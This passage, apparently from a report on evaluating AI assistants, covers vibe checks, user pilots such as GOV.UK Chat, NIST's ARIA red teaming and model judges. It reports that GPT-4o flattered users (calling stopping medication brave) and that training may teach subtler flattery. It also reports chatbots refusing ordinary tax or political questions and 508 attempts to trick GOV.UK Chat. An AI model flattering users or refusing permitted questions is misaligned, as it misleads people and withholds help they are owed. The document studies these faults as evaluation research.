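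The testers' report was also hard to act on. Nobody can check whether a model feels slightly off, or tell an engineer to fix it. If a tester had written "it told me that stopping my medication was brave" and attached the conversation, managers could have tried to reproduce the problem, asked for 50 similar prompts that afternoon, and counted how many replies encouraged the user. The vibe check found a real problem that the metrics had missed, but because nobody named it, the good metrics easily outweighed it.

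### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline and A/B tests. It planned to invite some users to try certain models before launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

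Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Better evidence came with GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes sycophancy results from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. On a fixed set of messages designed to provoke bad answers, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). The commentary also says that OpenAI measured sycophancy in traffic from early A/B tests, and that in preliminary results it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B measurement matters most here because OpenAI had blamed the April failure partly on A/B tests that lacked the right signals.

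OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further work for an update launched that October. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. It also added test prompts about emotional reliance on the model. In May, it had acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

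OpenAI therefore kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for GPT-5. These results can't show whether it kept its promise to listen to its expert testers. To show that, it would have to describe a launch it delayed because they had doubts, even though the metrics looked good.

The new tests may also miss subtler forms of the same fault. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that training against it could teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. Testers would also find this harder to detect. A reply that calls a bad business idea genius is easy to spot, but one that praises the idea's strengths and barely mentions its drawbacks could seem normal.

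### One doctor's test of America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". The next day, CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported what it got right and wrong.

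A test like this can expose a fault that a check against the sources would miss. The site's promise is about groundedness, or whether answers match their sources, and its health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control. A physician who knows the research could recognise a false answer even if it accurately repeated an agency's page. Gounder also had no stake in the launch, since she works for neither the government nor the chatbot's developers.

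A single dangerous answer is enough to show that the system can produce it and to justify a fix. But the public can't learn how often the chatbot is wrong from 37 questions chosen by a journalist. Gounder had good reason to ask about vaccines and autism, where the government's position is controversial, but many users will want to know about clinic hours or insurance. The chatbot could be wrong often on her list but rarely in ordinary use, or the reverse if ordinary users phrase their questions less clearly than a doctor does.

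The chatbot's behaviour also varied between users and over time. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported the day after launch that some users got answers about the 2020 election and others got refusals. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including the one about that election, but later stopped answering certain political questions. These reports concern politics, not health, but they show that one person's results may not match what others see, or what the same person would see a few days later. An outside tester can allow for this by asking each question several times from different accounts and publishing the full, timestamped replies.

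CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study from February 2025 in which researchers asked five chatbots the same 50 questions, 10 on each of five health subjects. The researchers could therefore compare the chatbots fairly. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they judged half of all the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. They had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so that figure doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would have got a bad answer.

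### Similar testers and favourite prompts

OpenAI's vibe checkers are experienced model designers, and the refund assistant's would be shop staff. Both groups know things that most users don't, and they write prompts differently from those users. An employee might type "refund deadline, no receipt?", while the widow might send a long message that ends with her question. If the assistant handles short questions well but fails to follow long ones, the staff could test it all week without discovering the problem.

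Itzhak and colleagues examined how much this matters in an experiment on programming tasks. They reduced informal testing to two choices, what a person asks and how that person judges the reply, and built software that imitates both. Language models played four kinds of user, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and judged pairs of answers to 100 programming problems. If only one answer contained working code, it won. Otherwise, the judges compared qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what that user cared about. The researchers used each problem as originally written, with neutral changes of wording, and rewritten as that user might have asked it. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against the older GPT-4o:

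| Simulated user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

With the original wording, the simulated beginner nearly always preferred GPT-4o and the simulated developer nearly always preferred GPT-5.1. A team of only developers would have agreed with one another and chosen the wrong model for beginners who used that wording. When the prompts reflected what a beginner would ask, GPT-5.1 won easily. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers that go straight to the solution, so asking it for more explanation may have been enough.

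The evidence that the judge matters is stronger than the evidence that the prompt matters. Six graduate students made some of the same comparisons from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original prompts, they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time. Agreement was lower on the rewritten prompts, which produced longer answers, but there were only eight such comparisons and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Rewriting a prompt also changed its length, context and requested style at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Still, a team planning a vibe check can reasonably conclude that it should invite people who resemble its users and ask them to bring their own questions.

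Testers also tend to reuse favourite prompts, as Itzhak and colleagues found in their survey. Reuse makes versions easy to compare but leaves other requests untested. A tester who always asks the refund assistant about a damaged coat won't learn how it handles a request involving a bereavement. The returns manager could keep two or three familiar prompts and take the rest from recent customer messages.

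Vibe checks often leave no record. If a colleague just mentions that the assistant seemed curt, nobody can later find the reply or repeat the test on a new version to see whether the problem is gone. Saving the conversation, the date and the version takes a minute and solves most of this. The saved conversations still don't give an error rate, because testers look for problems and remember the worst replies.

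A manager under pressure to release a product will usually find it easier to dismiss a colleague's unease than a failed test. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the GPT-4o update, though nothing in OpenAI's account shows that this caused the April failure.

A team can reduce this risk by deciding before the vibe check how it will respond to an objection. The shop might agree that if any tester says something feels wrong, it will delay the launch by one day while that tester and a colleague read 50 conversations and write down the first thing that bothers them in each. If their notes point to the same fault, the shop can name it, count how often it occurs and decide whether to fix it before launch; if they find nothing, the shop can launch a day late.

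## The case for pilots with real users

User pilots are limited releases to real users before wide release. People who favour them argue that reviewers should judge answers to the unexpected messages real users send, because staff can't reliably make them up. For example, a returns manager can invent a message from a widow, but real ones will surprise her. One might be 300 words long, begin with the funeral and never quite ask for a refund.

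Real users also misunderstand answers and act on them. A customer told to "enclose the receipt" may email a photo of it. A rater can mark the promise of payment in five working days as unsupported, but the shop learns how much the promise matters only when a customer phones in distress on the sixth day.

Many teams would like to skip pilots and rely on tests with saved prompts. Schultzberg (2026), a product manager at Spotify, concludes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* that this can work, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop being true. In his example, saved-prompt tests explain 60% of the variation in results with real users, but a simple analysis gives only 24% because of noise in the measurements. Saved-prompt tests can therefore be better than they look, but a team needs results from real users to find that out.

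Supporters of pilots admit users in stages and review the answers before each expansion, to avoid experimenting on everyone at once. Suppose a shop's model leaves the receipt out of one refund reply in 20. A first stage with 20 customers would expose about one to the fault, while a launch to 10,000 would expose about 500. Before each stage, the shop should decide what it wants to learn and what result would make it stop.

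### GOV.UK Chat in 2023

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, has published one of the fullest accounts of a staged release. Its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, uses retrieval-augmented generation over the site's guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services.

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2024) describes five phases of about two weeks each. The first three were internal and included an exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase. The results were positive, so GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. At every stage, experts judged the answers and the pages the system retrieved.

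Of the 157 people who replied to a survey after the fifth phase, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of what a government site requires, and they saw a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. GDS kept working on the system instead of releasing it, though a team that had only the survey could easily have decided to launch.

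The trial also found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The internal phases were unlikely to uncover this problem because colleagues who are trying to break a system already assume that it can go wrong.

### Two public pilots

The next pilot began in November 2024. The Government Digital Service put a link on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Experts from HMRC, the UK tax authority, scored the accuracy of answers as the team revised the system. The team also compared answers with examples its content designers had written.

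A second pilot followed in October 2025, inside the GOV.UK app. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a limit of 2,000 users, who would lose access after four weeks. By the time of this pilot, GDS had replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and 641 people asked 2,670 in the app pilot. The researchers studied them in several ways:

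| Method | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing answers | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs and 419 conversations, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 questions within the system's scope |
| Analysing usage | 4,764 user journeys | 641 users |
| Survey | 576 replies | 45 replies |
| Watching and interviewing people | 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each; 15 people who kept diaries for a week, with 30 hours of interviews and observation | 12 people observed |
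| Other | Close reading of 29 conversations | 144 people who gave feedback on different answer speeds and formats |

Usage records, diaries and interviews make up for each other's gaps. A usage record may show that someone closed the chat after one answer, but not whether they had what they needed or gave up, which a diary or an interview can show. But estimating how often people give up takes thousands of usage records, and 15 diarists are too few.

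In the web pilot, GDS noticed that people sometimes got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence. GDS then made the assistant ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. Some users also wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the assistant can't offer.

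The two pilots drew 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and GDS says its safeguards stopped all of them. A minister made the same claim about the October pilot in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is encouraging, although the count can include only recognised attempts.

GDS had not compared the 2023 version with the site's ordinary search. According to DSIT, research during the web pilot made that comparison and found the assistant faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to searching it. Users did, however, find the assistant a better starting point for exploring a topic, because it draws on several pages at once.

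### What GDS counts as accurate

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria:

- Groundedness: answers strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content.
- Relevance and answer rate: answers address the question, and the system correctly handles questions outside its scope.
- Factual accuracy: GOV.UK sources confirm every fact.
- Factual completeness: answers include all necessary details.
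- Reliability: performance and answers are consistent.
- Reputational safety: the system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate answers that could embarrass the government.

Each change to the system had to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. The team used model judges and other automated tests to check changes quickly. Experts then read conversation logs to find faults the tests had missed, and live monitoring now flags suspect answers for people to review. Tone is not a separate criterion among the six, but a second model call checks the tone of each answer before the user sees it.

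GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It credits its data scientists and better underlying models, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Assessors count an answer as accurate, and so include it in the 90%, only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Government Digital Service (GDS) staff say that an "inaccurate" answer has often dealt with some parts of a question but not others, so many of the failures are omissions, not inventions. That is reassuring if the assistant left out a minor exception, but the refund reply shows that an omission can cost someone money. Readers also can't tell from the 90% whether one answer in 100 or one in 20 contains a false statement. The figure would be much more informative if GDS reported false statements and omissions separately.

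Its factual accuracy criterion is also closer to groundedness as other evaluators define it, so an answer that repeats an out-of-date page will pass.

The accuracy figure also has to be read alongside the answer rate, because a system can raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions. If the 90% covers only questions that the assistant answered, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The rest get no answer or one that fails the standard. GDS accepts some of this because it prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one.

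### More accurate, but no more satisfying

In the app pilot's survey, 64% of respondents were satisfied with GOV.UK Chat, compared with just under 65% in 2023, although accuracy had risen considerably in the meantime. The two surveys are too different to conclude from this that users don't notice accuracy or don't care about it.

The 2023 participants had accepted an invitation to try a chatbot on the web. The 2025 participants were iPhone users who had installed a test version of an app, and only 45 of the 641 replied. The 64% therefore represents about 29 people, and three different answers would have changed it by almost 7 percentage points. The web pilot's 576 survey replies would give a more reliable comparison, but GDS's summary of the pilots includes no satisfaction figure from them.

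Expectations may have risen as well. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites a finding by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might be less impressed by the government's than a newcomer would have been in 2023.

Slow replies could also have cancelled out some of the benefit of better answers. The assistant took an average of 10.7 seconds to reply, and GDS found that newer models were more powerful but slower. When its researchers simulated faster replies, satisfaction went up. Users could easily notice a ten-second wait without realising that the answer was more complete than it would have been two years earlier.

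Satisfaction is a poor substitute for expert review. In 2023, roughly two-thirds of respondents were satisfied with a system that the experts judged too inaccurate to release.

### Evidence since the launch

Before the official launch, the Government Digital Service (GDS) added one more stage, making the assistant available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicising it. By the launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. GDS staff reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, but gave no new accuracy figure. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000, who have to opt in to use the assistant. Even after the launch, most of the app's users had probably never tried it. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still called the assistant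 experimental.

The most specific evidence since then comes from an outside group, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance. In May, LITRG asked the assistant a series of common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) praises the assistant's answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the assistant replied that no tax would arise. UK law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large amount.

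The testers also posed as someone with a £33,000 pension and asked whether they had to pay back their "heating payment". The assistant answered no. The government reclaims winter fuel payments from people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, so the answer would be wrong for a pensioner who also had £3,000 of other taxable income. The reply then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader could easily stop at "No". Supporters of pilots have this kind of question in mind. The person asking doesn't mention other income because they don't know it matters, while a test question written by a tax expert probably would mention it.

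Which?, a UK consumer organisation, found different faults. Its writer asked three times how to reduce inheritance tax and got refusals, then rephrased the question and still got no answer. When asked about rental income, the assistant gave the main thresholds and the registration deadline but didn't explain that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses.

LITRG suspects that accuracy on tax is below 90%, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives the group's overall view that the assistant helps people find the right guidance but may still have limited accuracy. Both outside tests were informal and used questions the testers chose, so neither can overturn the 90% figure, but they show that serious errors remained after two pilots and a soft launch. GDS could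 settle much of the doubt by having experts score a random sample of post-launch conversations and publishing the results by topic.

Other governments are also testing in public. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported on a similar trial in August.

### Three kinds of testing in NIST's ARIA

In a public pilot, people with ordinary questions and people trying to cause trouble use the same system at the same time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it announced in 2024. ARIA tests applications in three ways:

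- In model testing, evaluators check whether an application can do what its developer says it can.
- In red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules or produce harmful output.
- In field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life, and evaluators examine what happens.

NIST started with a pilot round that used invented tasks. In one, an assistant has to talk about television programmes without giving away their plots. In another, it has to plan meals for people with particular needs.

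Using all three on the same application helps a team decide how urgent a fault is. Suppose the refund assistant promises a payment date only after a red teamer demands one six times. The shop should fix that eventually. If field testers get the same promise by asking "how do I return this coat?", the shop should fix it before anyone else uses the assistant.

However, a field tester with an assigned task has less at stake than a real user. Someone pretending to need a refund won't be short of money if the assistant is wrong, and may read the reply less anxiously than a customer who needs the money. This kind of field testing is therefore safer for participants than the GOV.UK pilots, but less realistic.

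### From good answers to good outcomes

The GOV.UK pilots mostly measured answers and what users thought of them. Some supporters of pilots want to go further and find out whether people end up better off. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, published a playbook for this with two partners, The Agency Fund and IDinsight. It is for people who build generative AI tools in low- and middle-income countries, such as maths tutors and farming advisers. *About this playbook* sets out four levels of evaluation:

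1. Model: does the system perform as intended?
2. Product: do people start using it and keep using it?
3. User: does it change what they know, feel and do?
4. Impact: do people with access to it have better outcomes, such as larger harvests?

The levels come in this order because failure at one usually prevents success at the next. Farmers will stop using an adviser that gives poor answers, and it can't improve their harvests if they ignore it. After a disappointing result at a later level, the team often returns to an earlier one.

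Organisations that used the playbook asked to see how their peers applied it, so the Center for Global Development published case studies in December 2026, which it announced in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*. An earlier case study from the Center, *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, goes through all four levels for FarmerChat, Digital Green's advice service with about 1.6 million users in six countries. Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote the account, so it isn't independent, but it is fairly frank about what remains unproven.

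At the first level, Digital Green compared its model's answers to realistic questions with ideal responses. On one test of crop advice, extra training raised the model's average recall, the share of the correct material it produced, from 0.26 to above 0.5. Recall improved much more for some crops than for others. Farming experts continue to review real conversations and rate the answers so the team can see what to improve next.

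At the second level, the team changed one thing at a time to isolate the cause of each result. Removing a long registration form raised the share of people who completed sign-up by 21%. Waiving data charges through one phone company coincided with a 31% rise in questions, which suggests cost had been keeping poorer farmers away. People who used illustrated stories had longer sessions, but the team couldn't tell whether they were interested or confused.

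For the third level, around seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had taken action on their farms because of the advice. This figure may overstate the advice's effect, because people may misremember, give the answer they think the surveyor wants, or have planned to do the same thing anyway. Some may also have followed bad advice.

Digital Green is therefore running randomised trials with two research institutions to compare farmers who have access to the service with those who don't. The Center for Global Development treats the survey as a reason to fund a trial, not a replacement for one.

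GDS could test GOV.UK Chat in a similar way by randomly offering it to some people who are about to claim a benefit, then comparing how many in each group file a correct claim. Neither satisfaction nor accuracy scores can measure this, because a person can receive an accurate answer and still fill in the form wrongly. For the refund assistant, the shop could compare how many customers in each group get their money on the first attempt.

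These trials are slow, and the product may change before the results arrive. Digital Green had to decide which parts of its service to keep revising and which to leave unchanged long enough to measure. A small shop would probably do better to count failed refund claims each month than to run a formal trial.

### Volunteers and rare harms

Most people don't volunteer for pilots. The first GOV.UK pilot recruited from business pages, and the second from people with iPhones who were willing to install test software. People who struggle with technology, or who are applying for a benefit in a crisis, are less likely to have taken part in either, and they may also ask the questions that are hardest to answer.

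FarmerChat shows how much recruitment can matter. Women make up only 35% of its users, and interviews suggested that many women were wary because they had little trust in a male-dominated sector. Digital Green found that redesigning the service to seem credible and relevant to women won over more of them than spending more on recruitment. In a survey, Kenyan women who used the service were very willing to recommend it, but from that survey alone the team would have learned almost nothing about the women who stayed away. A shop can reduce this bias by offering its pilot to randomly chosen customers and recording who declines.

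Pilots can also miss rare harms. Suppose a dangerous answer occurs once in every 10,000 questions. In a pilot with 23,838 questions, like GOV.UK Chat's first, there is about a 91% chance that at least one person will receive such an answer. But if experts review 1,084 randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs, there is only about a 10% chance that they will see one. A pilot can therefore expose someone to a serious fault without the team finding out. Automatic monitoring can make detection more likely if it recognises the fault.

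Teams can't count on the user to report a wrong answer either. The person who asked about giving a house to their sister would have no reason to complain about a clear, friendly answer from the government. They might learn it was wrong only when a tax bill arrived, long after a four-week pilot had ended.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Unlike a rater, a pilot user may act on a bad answer and be harmed by it. Which? explains that people who follow a wrong tax answer from GOV.UK Chat still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. Which? thinks users are unlikely to win on these grounds, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance.

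The warnings and source links help people who use them. When people first open the app version, it explains the assistant's purpose, encourages them to check answers and describes how GDS uses their conversations. For human review, DSIT's official record relies on users to check answers against the linked pages. This gives users the hardest part of the evaluation, although they are the people least able to do it. Many came to the assistant to avoid reading those pages, and GDS had already found in 2023 that some dismissed the risk of error.

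An organisation running a pilot can take on some of the risk that users would otherwise bear. The shop could honour any promise its assistant makes during the trial and have staff read each day's conversations. If it has a way to reach customers who received a wrong answer, it could also contact them before they act on it. GOV.UK Chat stores conversations separately from people's login identities, which protects their privacy but probably makes it harder to send a correction. A government also can't easily waive a tax bill when its chatbot makes a mistake, so it has more reason than a shop to have experts check answers on subjects where mistakes are costly before the public sees them.

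## The case for handing most judging to models

Experts scored fewer than one in 20 of the answers in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, whereas a model judge could have scored all of them. Supporters of model judging argue that human raters are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They want people to write the criteria and check the model's judgments, and the model to score most of the answers.

Models can grade answers much faster and more cheaply than people can. At 73 seconds per answer, the pace that Rashkin and colleagues' raters reached with practice, one person would need about 200 hours to read 10,000 replies from the refund assistant. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of having models grade open-ended answers, using four sets of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest method, giving the judge a single rubric, was also the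 most accurate. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders, for less than a thousandth of the time and money. That is a good reason to replace crowd workers with a model, but a weaker one to replace an expert such as the returns manager.

Anthropic has advised developers to prioritize volume, because many automatically graded questions are better than a few that people grade carefully by hand. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an assistant handling a refund for a frustrated customer. A model judge checks whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its reply on the policy, while ordinary software checks whether the refund went through. The guide also describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading by hand to model judges. Descript's product team writes the criteria, and people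 still check the judges' grades periodically.

### Building and testing a judge

A team starts with human labels. Husain, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, recommends finding one expert in the subject, having that person review a set of outputs, and revising the judge's prompt until the judge's verdicts agree acceptably with the expert's. In Willison's (2024) summary of the labelling step, the expert answers yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and explains each verdict in enough detail that the explanation can be used as an example in the judge's prompt. Husain warns against scores from 1 to 5, so the refund assistant's team would need a separate yes-or-no question for each quality.

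The prompt can be short. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes one used to judge groundedness at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search-technology evaluations. GPT-4o receives a sentence from an answer and the passage that the sentence cites, along with a warning that fluent text may contain small inaccuracies and a suggestion to test whether "according to the citation" could go in front of the sentence, much as Rashkin and colleagues' raters did. It must then reply with only "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

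More detailed instructions may not help a model judge much. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested several models with increasingly detailed prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about general quality, 0.468 when it named a specific quality, and 0.469 when it also defined that quality and described each score. Human raters at Google, by contrast, agreed far more once they had guidelines. GPT-4 Turbo's scores seem to have depended mostly on the meanings it had already learned for words like "coherence", which is a problem for a team that defines them differently. These were older models, though, and some weaker ones did benefit from the full rubric.

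The team then tests the judge on answers it has kept aside. If the returns manager labels 300 replies and keeps changing the prompt until the judge agrees with her on all of them, she may have fitted the prompt to those replies. She could instead use 120 for examples and revisions and save 180 for a final test, making sure that the 180 include plenty of faulty replies. Suppose the test for invented promises gives these results:

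| | Manager found an invented promise | Manager found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the reply | 32 | 7 |
| Judge passed the reply | 8 | 133 |
| Total | 40 | 140 |

The judge caught 32 of the 40 faulty replies, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It passed 133 of the 140 good ones, so its specificity is 0.95. These figures are more useful than the overall agreement of 92%, because when most replies are good, a judge can miss many of the faulty ones and still have high agreement. She also has to repeat the test for each quality, since a judge that reliably catches invented promises could still miss an inappropriate greeting.

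### How often researchers check their judges

Yang and colleagues surveyed 3,334 papers on language generation from four conferences and found that model judges had overtaken human evaluation. Model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against human judgments.

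That 16% is a share of all the papers, including those that used no judge. Among the papers that used one, about a third of those from 2025 checked it against human ratings, as did 254 of 679 (37%) over the whole period. Many of the others could have done so easily. Of the 179 papers that used both people and a judge but didn't compare them, about three-quarters had used both to measure at least one of the same qualities.

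After allowing for year, conference and type of task, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, possibly because researchers who evaluate thoroughly use several methods. The figures don't show that model judges are replacing human evaluators.

Yang and colleagues also used 70 papers to compare judges' ratings with people's on each quality. Judges matched people moderately well on overall quality. On fluency and coherence, the median correlation was about 0.4 or lower, with wide variation between studies, and judges failed to match people on whether a text was useful for its task. Modern models rarely write clumsy sentences, so part of the problem with fluency may be that the texts differed too little for anyone to rank them reliably. That explanation is less convincing for usefulness, which is closer to what the refund assistant's customers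 care about.

The survey itself used this method, with language models reading the papers and people checking samples of their work. The models' combined answer on whether a paper used a model judge matched the human answer for 95% of 110 papers. But when extracting detailed comparisons between model judges and people, the models found about four results per paper while people found 14, mainly because converting the papers to plain text had destroyed many tables. The researchers therefore used the human extractions to analyze individual qualities.

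### Groundedness, tone and relevance

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters on answers from 45 systems. When the raters worked from scratch, they chose the same one of three support labels as GPT-4o 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, labeling 18% of sentences as unsupported compared with the raters' 35%, but it ranked the systems in much the same order. In a second group of topics, raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%, though some of that rise may have come from raters deferring to it.

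*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) shows how similar averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. The researchers built an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, and had people and GPT-5.4 score its answers from 0 to 2. For groundedness, the averages were 1.63 and 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than people did, averaging 1.44 against 1.24, and kappa was 0.14. A team could use this judge to estimate average groundedness, but not to decide which answers to fix.

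Results on tone are more encouraging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds. The ratings covered 21 questions, such as whether the response would make the person feel understood. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini was more reliable than the crowd workers. However, the 0.58 compares single experts with each other, while the 0.60 compares Gemini with the median of all three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's ratings. Gemini may therefore be slightly less reliable than a single expert.

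Gemini did worst where the experts disagreed with each other. Experts agreed well on whether a response gave practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experiences (0.29). A model could probably check whether a refund reply acknowledges the customer's loss, but both people and models find it harder to judge whether the acknowledgement seems sincere.

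Model judges can also be too literal. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. One model interpreted an interviewer's remark, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," as astonishment. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". The judge gave full marks to another interpretation that repeated the topic of a remark, though people found it weak. It also gave 59 of the 60 a perfect score for coherence, so that score was useless for comparing them.

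This disagreement arises partly because people and the judge were scoring different things. The judge's faithfulness score measured whether an interpretation stayed within the source, while people rated whether it captured what the speaker meant. Han and colleagues suggest using judges to rule out weak models before people compare the rest. In their study, people and the judge ranked the same two models lowest. With only five models, though, the correlation of 0.60 between their overall rankings wasn't statistically significant.

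Some researchers would let models write the criteria too. Siro and colleagues had five models each write a rubric for four kinds of text, and most of the criteria matched ones that people had written. The models also applied their own rubrics fairly consistently. But criteria with the same name didn't always work equally well when other models used them. When several models rated chat replies using Llama's definition of relevance, their reliability was 0.73. When they used its definition of relevance for summaries of biomedical papers, their reliability was 0.03, which is almost no agreement.

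Their results with human-written rubrics are also weaker than the correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 they report for chat replies. Their detailed figures show correlations with human scores of about 0.8 on one set of replies, but only 0.31 to 0.65 on the other. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. A shop can reasonably ask a model to suggest criteria, but the returns manager should decide which to keep.

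### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge reads all 10,000 refund replies and flags 12% for invented promises. The true rate is probably lower. The judge flags some good replies by mistake and misses some faulty ones, and when faults are rare, the false alarms outnumber the misses. The manager's 180 labels make it possible to correct for both. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

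Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 12% flagged, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Of the 1,200 flagged replies, about 750 would contain an invented promise and 450 would be false alarms. The judge would miss nearly 190 more.

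Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for the small number of human labels. For the shop, that interval runs from about 4% to 14%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity from only 140 good replies, because a small error in the specificity greatly changes the estimated number of false alarms. More labels from the manager would narrow the interval, but running the judge on another 10,000 replies would barely change it.

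The manager could also have skipped the judge and read 180 replies chosen at random. At a true rate of 9.3%, her margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, slightly smaller than with the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same on votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat using the same human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. At the shop's fault rate, a judge equally accurate on good and faulty replies would need to be right about 93% of the time to do better than the manager alone.

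The judge is still useful to the shop. It gives staff a list of 1,200 replies, more than half of which are faulty, while most replies in a random sample would be good. The shop can also rerun the judge every night without new labels, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### When the correction fails

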